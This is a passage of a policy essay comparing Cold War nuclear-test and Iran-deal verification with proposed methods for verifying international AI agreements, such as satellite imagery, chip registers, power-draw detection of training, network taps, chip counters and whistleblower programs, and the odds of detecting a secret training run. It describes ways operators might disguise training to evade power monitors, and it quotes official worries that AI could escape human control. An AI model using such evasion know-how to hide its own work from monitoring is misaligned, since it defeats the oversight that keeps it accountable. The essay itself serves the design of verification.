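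This calculation covers only random errors. A wrong correction for geology would shift every estimate in the same direction, however many tests the analysts measured. The skeptics therefore had a good reason to want more data about the Soviet sites, and ratifying the treaty would have provided some.

CORRTEX instead used a cable, which technicians lowered into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing indicated the yield. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX was not significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement. CORRTEX also required the testing country's cooperation, so it could not detect a secret test under a complete ban.

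In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the Soviets measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, and the Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on September 14. Ifft says that both sides came away more confident that they could verify the treaty. But according to the Washington Post, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, slightly over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. An American ambassador said that the yield was clearly legal, and he may well have been right, since the readings were within the method's margin of error, a defense the Soviets could have offered for their own tests for years.

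The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, with new provisions for on-site measurement, and it took effect that December. By then it mattered less, because both countries had tested bigger warheads before the limit took effect and more accurate missiles had reduced the need for high yields. The Bush administration also said it would need an undefined period of experience with the treaty before considering further limits.

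Ifft thinks the dispute began with real scientific uncertainty, which political leaks about Soviet cheating then made much worse. Van der Vink and Paine call the debate "largely spurious". Neither account is neutral, because Ifft helped write the treaty and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned on the issue and ran its own monitoring stations near the Soviet site. All three authors agree that the American estimates were too high. Ifft says seismologists eventually accepted lower British figures as more accurate, but he says he still does not know whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit.

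### Who decides what is adequate

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) asks why negotiators agreed on verification for some treaties but not others. She argues that they succeed when the most important people at home and abroad want the underlying limit and believe that workable checks will not cost too much. She gives two reasons for the failures. The superpowers checked each other as adversaries, which increased the pressure to cheat and to spy, and opponents of significant limits made a difficult technical problem harder in order to block them. Her history ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily.

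On this view, how much verification a government calls adequate is a political settlement. Scientists can estimate the smallest explosion a network will probably detect, but that estimate doesn't settle how much remaining risk a country should accept. Ola Dahlman, a Swedish expert who spent decades on test-ban monitoring, writes in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010) that adequacy is "in the eye of the beholder". During the negotiations for a complete ban, someone proposed defining adequate verification as whatever "satisfies all concerned".

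Gallagher took part in these politics herself. Her CV lists a post as executive director of the US government's test-ban task force in 2000 and 2001, when it was trying to rescue the treaty (Gallagher 2026). The post gave her a reason to see the treaty's opponents as obstructive, but she had published the thesis ten years earlier.

Cavity decoupling shows how a real technical doubt can serve a political purpose. A bomb that goes off inside a large underground cavity shakes the surrounding rock less than one packed tightly into the ground, so it produces a weaker seismic signal. Nobody seriously disputes the effect. But a cheater would need to find a suitable cavity, keep radioactive gas from leaking out, and hide the other signs of a test. Daley writes that opponents of a ban could assume a cheater would manage all of this and call any remaining possibility of a hidden test unacceptable,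 while supporters could stress how difficult it was and what would happen to a country that was caught.

Both arguments were partly technical, and experiments could improve either one, but they could not have settled the dispute because the two sides were willing to accept different amounts of risk. Under Nitze's standard, an opponent of a test ban would have to say how large a muffled test must be to matter militarily. Otherwise, better sensors only lead him to worry about a smaller bomb.

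The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 was especially open to this argument. The National Research Council explains that it is a "zero-yield" treaty, which means it forbids even the smallest nuclear explosion. Every monitoring system misses some explosions below a certain size, so an opponent could correctly say that nobody could verify full compliance.

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, who had led the fight against the INF Treaty, now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and held the test ban there. In October 1999 the Republican leadership allowed a vote at short notice. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, but the Senate rejected it with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Clinton's poor relations with Republicans after his impeachment trial that year probably hurt its chances.

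Opponents of a test ban argued that small tests would escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its aging warheads to be sure they worked. Better monitoring could have weakened only the first objection, so a senator who held both had no reason to change his vote when the sensors improved.

Clinton then asked General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to review the treaty. In January 2001, in the last weeks of Clinton's presidency, Shalikashvili concluded that it would serve American interests. He wrote that monitoring also deters tests too small to detect reliably, because the cheater cannot be sure they will go undetected. This is a reasonable answer to the argument about decoupling, but the Bush administration that followed opposed ratification.

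### What twenty years of joint testing achieved

Supporters of careful verification can fairly reply that some of the doubts were sound and that scientists eventually resolved many of them. In 1958 the experts were trying to design a worldwide detection network using data from a single underground explosion. A government that relied on their early estimates would have taken a large risk.

The best evidence for this reply is the Group of Scientific Experts. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, a disarmament conference in Geneva set it up on July 22, 1976, to consider how countries could cooperate in detecting underground tests. Specialists from more than 50 countries took part over the next two decades, through some of the worst years of the Cold War. They agreed on common procedures, ran several large trials of a seismic network and built a prototype data center. Much of this work went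 into the 1996 treaty, which provides for 321 monitoring stations in more than 90 countries.

Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1982 to 1996, gives mostly practical reasons for its success. It had a long-term mandate that diplomats did not have to renew every year, and only two chairmen in twenty years. He recommends that experts on other subjects work in the same way, under mandates that do not commit any government to negotiate. Under such a mandate, a government that opposes a limit can still send its scientists. The group is the closest historical model for research before a deal.

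The group's work could not make governments want a treaty. That work began in 1976, but negotiations for the ban started only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Washington and Moscow had both stopped testing. The group's work was ready by then, and negotiators finished in under three years. Without it, they would probably have taken longer and might have missed the opportunity.

The network has also worked in practice. Ploughshares' undated article *Bombers vs. verifiers* reports that the network had just detected a North Korean test. The article quotes Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, who expected the United States to ratify "within a year", but it still has not done so.

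### The Iran nuclear deal

In the test-ban disputes, hawks could usually say that the monitoring was unfinished. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors unusually broad powers from the start, so it shows more clearly what hawks do when they get much of the inspection they want.

Iran agreed with six world powers to cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98% and its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by about two-thirds. In return, those governments lifted many sanctions. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would then need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for one bomb. The deal fits Nitze's reasoning because the extra months would give Washington time to respond to cheating.

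Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could visit the enrichment plants daily and monitor them continuously with seals and electronic instruments. The deal also let them track uranium from the mines for 25 years and monitor the production of key centrifuge parts for 20. To build a secret enrichment plant, Iran would therefore also have needed a secret supply of uranium and a secret centrifuge factory.

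Inspectors could also ask to visit undeclared sites. If Iran refused, a commission of the parties could order it to open the site, and the procedure would take at most 24 days. Iran, Russia and China together did not have enough votes to block the order. Critics objected that this fell far short of "anytime, anywhere" and gave Iran more than three weeks to clean up. American officials answered that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. That answer is convincing for enrichment but less so for other weapons work, such as testing detonators, which may involve no nuclear material.

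From January 2016, regular IAEA reports showed Iran keeping to the main limits. Twice in 2016 Iran slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, and each time it shipped the excess abroad. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said in May 2018 that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal the same week.

His own defense secretary, James Mattis, had told senators a few weeks earlier that the verification was "pretty robust". Mattis also said that the text read as if its drafters expected Iran to cheat. Robust verification that assumes cheating is almost exactly what advocates of "verify, don't trust" promise for AI, but it did not save the Iran deal.

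Inspection did not settle the Iran debate, mainly because most hawks objected to what the deal allowed. Several of its limits would expire after 10 or 15 years. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned Congress in March 2015, while the talks were still under way, that Iran could get a bomb by keeping the deal. Inspectors could not have answered that objection, since they would only have confirmed that Iran was complying. Hawks also complained that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, and that lifting sanctions would pay for both. No Republican senator supported the deal. It survived in Congress because it was not a treaty, and opponents fell two votes short of the 60 they needed to bring a resolution of disapproval to a vote.

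Some of the hawks' doubts about inspection were reasonable. Dahlman notes that inspectors can fairly easily confirm that a country's declarations are correct, but find it much harder to confirm that they are complete. In 2018 Israel revealed that it had taken a large archive of old weapons research from a warehouse in Tehran, and the IAEA later found traces of uranium at places that Iran had not declared. These discoveries showed that Iran had not been honest about its past, but they mostly concerned work from before 2004 and did not show that Iran was breaking the 2015 deal's limits.

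After the United States left the deal, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and stopped applying the additional inspection measures in 2021. The restrictions and most of the extra monitoring were gone within six years of the signing, although inspectors had not reported a serious violation while the United States was taking part.

### Delay in good faith and obstruction

One way to tell sincere doubts about verification from obstruction is to look at what the doubters did when someone offered to resolve them.

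In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk. Moscow agreed within months, but Washington then decided it could not supply the equipment because it had tightened technology controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That might have been an honest conflict between two policies, but the events of 1987 are harder to defend. Members of Congress proposed 12 American-run stations inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the plan while an official complained to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions.

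Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who had recently left the administration, wrote in September 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. The more time negotiators spent on a method irrelevant to a complete ban, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for one. Van der Vink and Paine, who quote him, also blame the structure of the government, since the agencies that judged whether a ban was verifiable opposed one.

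The Nixon and Ford administrations handled the same uncertainty differently. They accepted measurements with a factor-of-two error because they reasoned that repeated cheating would show up and a single illegal test would give Moscow little military advantage. They had stated their concerns and judged the monitoring against them. The Kennedy administration also acted for much of the time as if it wanted an agreement, reducing its demand from 20 inspections to seven.

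Sincere officials can still disagree about how much verification to demand. In 2003 and 2004, two State Department bureaus disagreed about North Korea, and both may have been right. The verification bureau wanted an agreement that could uncover a hidden uranium program, while the East Asia bureau feared that such demands would prevent any agreement, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*.

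The hawks who rejected the Iran deal were mostly open about their reasons. Two weeks after the US withdrew, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed 12 demands. One was access to every site in the country, but others required Iran to end all enrichment, stop developing nuclear-capable missiles and withdraw its forces from Syria, so Iran could not have satisfied him just by admitting more inspectors. An advocate who paid attention to such a list would at least know not to spend years improving the inspections.

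Obstruction was therefore only one cause of failure. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev both apparently wanted a complete test ban, but their governments could not agree on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of seismic events.

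## What could be checked about AI today and how much would be enough

Relatively crude ways to verify an AI agreement already exist. Satellites can photograph large data centers, and inspectors could start counting chips as soon as a government let them in. Hawks such as Sacks and McGuire say that nobody can verify an AI agreement, and they are right about the tool they would probably most like to have, which would prove from a distance what a Chinese data center is computing without revealing anything else. Nobody has shown that such a tool would withstand a government determined to fool it.

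The Institute for Progress says verification technology is immature. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on it, and most of the promising ideas have not become working prototypes. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to conduct large-scale inspections or shut down data centers. Without better tools, the institute warns, "pacing" AI development could become "a euphemism for pausing it". The missing technology therefore limits the kind of agreement that is possible more than it rules one out.

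According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is and obeys the rules, that known data centers are doing no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

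Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They expect that a cheater could get around the three technical layers until research has advanced a lot, but that the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance fairly soon. Their working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

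The table applies this to the main methods and adds satellites, chip accounting and inspection.

| Method | What it can establish | What the host country gives up | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data | Where large data centers are and roughly how much power they use | Very little | In use |
| Chip accounting | How many chips exist and who owns them | Sales and factory records | Partial estimates from public sources |
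| On-site inspection | That chips are where the owner says, or are switched off | Access to sensitive buildings | Possible now, with consent |
| Power sensors on site | Whether chips are probably training a model | Clues about work schedules | Tested on single chips and in simulation |
| Network taps | A tamper-evident record of what enters and leaves | Fingerprints of the traffic, and the data itself if challenged | Designed, with parts in pilot |
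| Re-running declared work | That the declared work gives the declared result | Code and data, inside a secure facility | In pilot |
| Security features in chips | What code ran, or how much computing a chip did | Depends on the design | Simple versions on sale, stronger ones years away |
| Whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows | Some control over its own staff | Ready to set up, effectiveness unknown |

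### Finding the chips

Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Analysts recognize these buildings mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller data centers are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check.

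Whether this is enough depends on where the agreement sets its ceiling. If H100s run at about half their top speed in practice, 10,000 of them perform around 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A site of that size, just small enough to escape notice, could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days but would need seven to eight months to reach 10²⁶. Satellites would therefore be a much better check on a high ceiling than on a low one, but a high ceiling also permits more dangerous models.

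Analysts can learn more from sales records and other public documents than from photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It could place just 15% of the total in specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to a company, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. An intelligence agency could presumably do better, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

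*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of trying to find secret data centers. One reason is that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, so a cheater may not need a large data center. The other is that few companies can make the chips. TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

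Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could still track new chips if the amount of compute needed for a violation fell. They expect finding chips that are already hidden to become impossible first. If all new chips went to monitored sites, governments would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. This is a good reason to start counting early, since every month without a register adds chips that somebody will have to find later.

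Their scheme would also halt production at any chip factory that inspectors could not track. They consider only whether this is technically feasible, not whether China would open or close its factories on those terms.

### What inspectors can do without new technology

Scher and Thiergart's main finding is that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. A future chip might prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, with the delay showing how far it is from each server. The chip would have to keep a secret key from its owner, who could otherwise use it to fake the answers. Until such chips exist, inspectors can visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them.

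Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do. Training a model on many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions produces only a modest amount of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips. Connections within a group would be fast, but those leading out of it would be too slow for a large training run. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

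The last resort is to switch the chips off. An inspector can confirm that a building is using no power without understanding anything about AI. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this fallback in judging that governments could control any chips that those governments had already found. A full pause is therefore easier to verify than a moderate slowdown, which leaves chips running and requires someone to work out what those chips are doing.

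Most of the verification approaches Scher and Thiergart examined need years of research, but the others weaken the claim that a deal has to wait for technology. A hawk can still refuse to let Chinese inspectors count chips in Virginia, but he would be objecting to the inspectors rather than to the state of the technology.

### Measuring power

Training uses power in a recognizable pattern. The chips compute, then use less power while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. A power meter can record this pattern without access to the model or its data. The verifier can also own the meter, so it doesn't have to trust readings from the operator's own chips.

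Much of the evidence is from the second half of 2026. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy, including on models his classifier had not seen. He also tried to disguise training as ordinary use, but did not claim to have tested every way of doing so.

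In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work that the operator was allowed to do and flagged anything different, instead of teaching a computer what training looks like. A verifier using this method does not have to guess how an operator will cheat. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200 that Amodo hosted. His monitor caught all 188 periods of training he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

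Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and his hypothetical operator did not adapt to the detector. The method also needs an initial recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making that recording, the monitor may miss training later without any sign that something is wrong.

Even a low rate of false alarms could be a problem at scale. This monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too little data for a reliable rate. But at that rate, 10,000 chips with one monitor each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to combine the signals somehow or use fewer sensors.

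One meter for a whole data center would be more practical. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this and found that a meter taking two readings a second would be fast enough. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. Of the eight ways they tried to hide the training, only one worked, and its strongest version concealed up to 73% of five-minute observations.

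Over a whole day, however, their method caught at least 87% of the runs disguised in this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. This could help an agreement even when detection fails, because a cheater who needs two or three times as much compute progresses more slowly and has more chips to hide.

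These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues generated all their power data with a mathematical model. They also note that other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the detector. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day per data center, a treaty covering 500 data centers would produce a false accusation about every two days unless inspectors had another way to check.

### Recording the traffic and re-running the work

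A verifier needs some record of the work to check which model a company is training and whether it followed the agreed procedure, because a power meter cannot show either. One approach is to tap every cable into a data center and save a hash of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the data. Nobody can read the data from the hash, but if the operator later changed the data, the hash would no longer match.

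*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed for this. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier receives only hashes of it. The verifier can later pick a hash and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the work and check whether it gives the declared result. The operator can watch every signal sent to the verifier, so neither side has to trust a processor the other might have tampered with.

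Spot checks can be very effective here. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported 0.1% of the records, no matter how much traffic there was. Checking thousands of records by computer should also cause less friction than the handful of site visits that governments argued over in the test-ban talks.

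The statistics cover only data centers that have taps, so a secret data center would leave no records to check. The taps are meant to stop anyone from secretly sending the results of a prohibited computation out through the cables, but they do not stop the computation itself. Inspectors would still have to watch the building for other ways to get the results out. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, though they expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

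A verifier who re-runs the work must decide which differences in the results are innocent, because two computers can run the same model on the same question and give slightly different answers. Both countries must also trust the facility that handles the data, and Scher and Thiergart call building such a facility "a tall order".

Two companies are testing parts of this system. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It is also working on power analysis and ways to prove a computer's memory has been wiped. Lucid Computing, a startup, has set up a testbed with H100 servers inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the institute's own experts attack the equipment without showing Lucid their test plan in advance. Lucid and the institute agree on publication rules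 before testing begins, and Amodo says the published results will include failures.

These pilots are the best sign that verification is moving from papers to equipment, and Lucid's arrangement sensibly addresses the suspicion that companies will test only what they know will work. But the descriptions come from the developers, who want to sell the technology, and Amodo gives no date for when either system should be ready to use. A rack is also a very small part of a data center with 100,000 chips, the scale Cankaya and colleagues are designing for.

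### Security features in the chips

A chip could in principle keep the most accurate record of its own work. Some Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program they have both approved while hiding their data from each other. An inspector could use it to test a company's model without receiving a copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says some governments could probably defeat this protection.

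A cap on training would benefit more from a tamper-resistant counter of the operations each chip performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are also the least mature. In one design, the counters and their security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, so space on the chip is not the obstacle. Nvidia's chips already contain counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can interfere with them.

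Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had it. If the firms had started when Ansari wrote, in April 2026, enough chips would have it between late 2031 and 2034. Experts disagree widely, and the UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to complete impossibility. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips, which would avoid much of the wait for new ones.

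Part of the disagreement is probably about how secure the device has to be. Ansari argues that it only needs to show whether someone has tampered with it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, because a broken seal is itself a warning. A government that insists on a tamper-proof device will wait much longer, possibly forever. The country that designs the chip could also hide a back door in it, so the US and China would each have reason to distrust chips designed by the other.

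### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty might also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers too. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to question staff.

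Nobody knows how well this would work against a government that chose its researchers for loyalty, but a simple calculation shows why the number of people involved matters. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 people would have a 63% chance of exposure within the year, and one with 20 people less than 10%. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures could be very different. If AI systems took over research, fewer people would know about a project, which would weaken the method that is easiest to set up today.

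The Institute for Progress expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking if an agreement is signed before the technical tools are ready. The agencies don't need the other side's permission, which should appeal to hawks. But they can't easily publish their evidence, as the argument over hidden Soviet missiles showed, so allies and skeptical senators might have to trust their conclusions.

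### Which limits these methods could check

The available methods are best suited to checking a cap on large training runs. Such a run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, often for months, so inspectors have a chance to notice it before the model is finished. Satellites, chip registers, power meters and insiders could each provide independent evidence.

The cap would become less useful over time, even if everyone obeyed it, because algorithms improve and models can do better by computing for longer when they answer a question. Daley therefore sees training compute as a practical warning sign for the near future and expects the parties would have to change what they monitor as the technology changed.

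Research on algorithms is much harder to check. Scher cites a study which found that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to come up with around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at the 2025 prices used in the MIRI draft, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works in a large model, so the later stages of their work are easier to detect.

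Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, and many involve watching people. Perhaps only tens of thousands of researchers can advance the most capable models. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it found a violation, though they would have to be sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had fooled it. Scher expects that a legal ban would deter most researchers, and guesses that research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative.

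A limit on the rate of self-improvement combines these difficulties. An AI system is not in training while it plans experiments or writes code for its successor. The power sensors that advanced most in 2026 would therefore do little to check this limit, which is the one Amodei and the signatories of the July letter care about most. Inspectors would need access to the system's output or to the company's staff.

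They could check some substitutes, such as the waiting period that Amodei proposes. Regular tests might also reveal that a model had improved more than the declared work could explain. Automation makes some monitoring easier to accept, because recording everything an AI system does raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything a person does. But someone can copy an automated researcher in minutes and run it in another building.

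Verification is therefore strongest for crude measures, such as a cap or a shutdown, and weakest for the narrow measures that would burden industry least. Any claim about whether AI limits can be verified needs to be about a specific limit.

### What else the inspectors would learn

A country may reject even a verification method that works, because of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. According to Daley, who applies their theory to AI, the problem is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter buildings where permitted and prohibited work happen side by side.

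Daley compares two older technologies to show what makes a technology easy or hard to check. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so the superpowers could count them from space. A fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Like a silo, an AI data center is easy to see if it is large enough, but like a fermentation tank, it has many uses, and the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day.

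An inspector checking that a training run had stayed below a cap might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected and how heavily the company used them. The answers would also show how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis and where its bottlenecks were, and they might reveal any work for the military.

Daley accepts that tools that give the inspector the answer and nothing else can help with this conflict, but argues that better monitoring can also leave less room for an agreement. Software that finds a prohibited training run in power readings can also reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The readings can also be kept, so the host must worry about what a rival could learn from them with the software of ten years from now.

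Better monitoring software could make an agreement impossible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Washington needs at least 60 power readings an hour to be confident that a Chinese data center is complying, and Beijing will provide up to 80 before it fears for its secrets. They can agree on any number from 60 to 80. If the software improves, Washington might need only 40 readings. But those 40 would also reveal much more than before, so Beijing might now provide no more than 30, and no number would be acceptable to both.

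Daley thinks the two sides could get stuck in a loop. The host restricts access because it fears spying, so the verifier is less certain. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard. Meeting it requires more access, which makes the host more fearful. As Gallagher found in the test-ban talks, measurements alone cannot end such an argument.

This could happen, but whether it does depends on which effect is larger. In the example, the two governments could still have made a deal if the software had reduced the number of readings Washington needed to 20. Designers can also influence the result. Cankaya and colleagues' device gives the verifier only hashes, which reveal almost nothing by themselves, and lets the operator see all outgoing data. A meter could likewise analyze the readings on the spot, report only "training" or "no training", and delete the rest.

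Daley recommends designing the monitoring from the start so that engineers can show what each channel reveals besides the fact it is supposed to check, and the inspected country can confirm what the inspectors kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley says they have not shown that they can do so across a whole treaty against a hostile government. He also wants both countries to agree beforehand on what kinds of cheating the tests should cover, because otherwise someone can always raise another kind when an agreement is close.

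### How likely detection has to be

Suppose that a country starts a secret training run that will take 13 weeks, and that its rival has a 5% chance of discovering the run in any given week. These numbers are invented. The chance of discovery before the run ends is

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%

Discovery in the last week may be too late, however. If the rival needs four weeks to confirm the evidence and respond, only the first nine weeks count, and the chance falls to

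1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

Nitze's standard of effective verification requires detecting a violation in time to respond, and Daley applies the same reasoning to AI. A system that discovers a training run only after someone has finished and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

A 37% chance of timely detection can't guarantee compliance, because a cheater would still succeed almost two times out of three, but it may be enough to deter cheating. In the earlier example of two countries that could limit AI or race, a country that trusted its partner had no reason to cheat once the chance of detection and response was at least one third. A 37% chance of timely detection reaches that level if the other government responds at least nine times out of ten when it detects cheating.

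The table shows how good the weekly monitoring would have to be for different standards, with the same 13-week run and four-week response.

| Required chance of timely detection | Weekly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| One third | 4.4% |
| One half | 7.4% |
| Two thirds | 11.5% |
| 90% | 22.6% |
| 99% | 40% |

A government that would be satisfied with one third could sign now, with the 5% it already has. One that wanted 90% would need monitoring more than four times as good, and one that wanted certainty could never sign. These governments could agree completely on how well the same monitoring equipment worked and still disagree on whether the treaty was verifiable. A hawk who calls the treaty unverifiable should therefore be able to say which row of the table he is using as his standard.

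The government could improve its odds without a better sensor. If it could respond in one week instead of four, the chance of discovering the run in time would rise from 37% to 46%. It could also combine several methods, as Baker and colleagues recommend. Two independent methods that each had a 5% weekly chance would find the run in time with 60% probability, and all six layers would do so with 94% probability. These combined estimates are probably too high because they assume the methods are independent, and a government that is good at hiding chips from satellites is probably also good at choosing people who will not talk.

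Waiting for better equipment makes sense if nothing else changes, but if algorithms also became more efficient, the secret run might take only six weeks. A rival that needs four weeks to respond would have two weeks to discover it. With a 5% chance of detection each week, the rival would have a 10% chance of discovering the run in time, and doubling the weekly chance would raise this to only 19%. Getting back to the original 37% would take a weekly chance about four times what it was when the government decided to wait.

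## Whether China would accept inspection

In 1987 Gorbachev wanted a missile treaty and accepted inspectors to get it. An AI limit would need a Chinese leader willing to do the same, and so far there is little sign of one. Several Chinese scholars argue for verified AI safety, but their proposals are milder than foreign inspection of Chinese data centers, and they do not speak for the government.

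### What the government has said

Chinese officials seem to worry about losing control of AI. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi urged countries to keep AI "always under human control". In September TC260, the body that sets China's AI standards, wrote that AI showed a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement and might escape human control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI wants a treaty and collects encouraging statements, so its list is probably not representative. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but did not call for slowing down, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

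Even so, the Foreign Ministry reacted coldly to Amodei's September essay. When a reporter asked about it, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the ministry also said AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that countries should develop it openly and inclusively.

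Many people took this as a refusal to slow down, and Sacks told Fox News that China had "already rejected" the idea. But Guo, as quoted, condemned the confrontation and mentioned neither a speed limit nor inspectors. Amodei had asked for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China in the same essay, so the reply is good evidence that Beijing dislikes the combination, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a limit without the controls.

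State media were harsher. The Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China", and an opinion article in China Daily called it a self-serving bid for profit. The post by the state-linked account Yuyuantantian bears more directly on inspection, because it demands that the United States first prove that safety rules bind American companies.

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the advisory firm Trivium China, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Her reading fits most of these statements. If she is right, an inspection plan presented as a way to catch Chinese cheating will get a poor initial reception in Beijing, even if it appeals to American hawks.

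### What Chinese scholars mean by verification

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, comes closest to the American slogan. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) writes that people usually want to rebuild trust before cooperating, and that this order is wrong. Cold War arms control "did not wait for trust". It used seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

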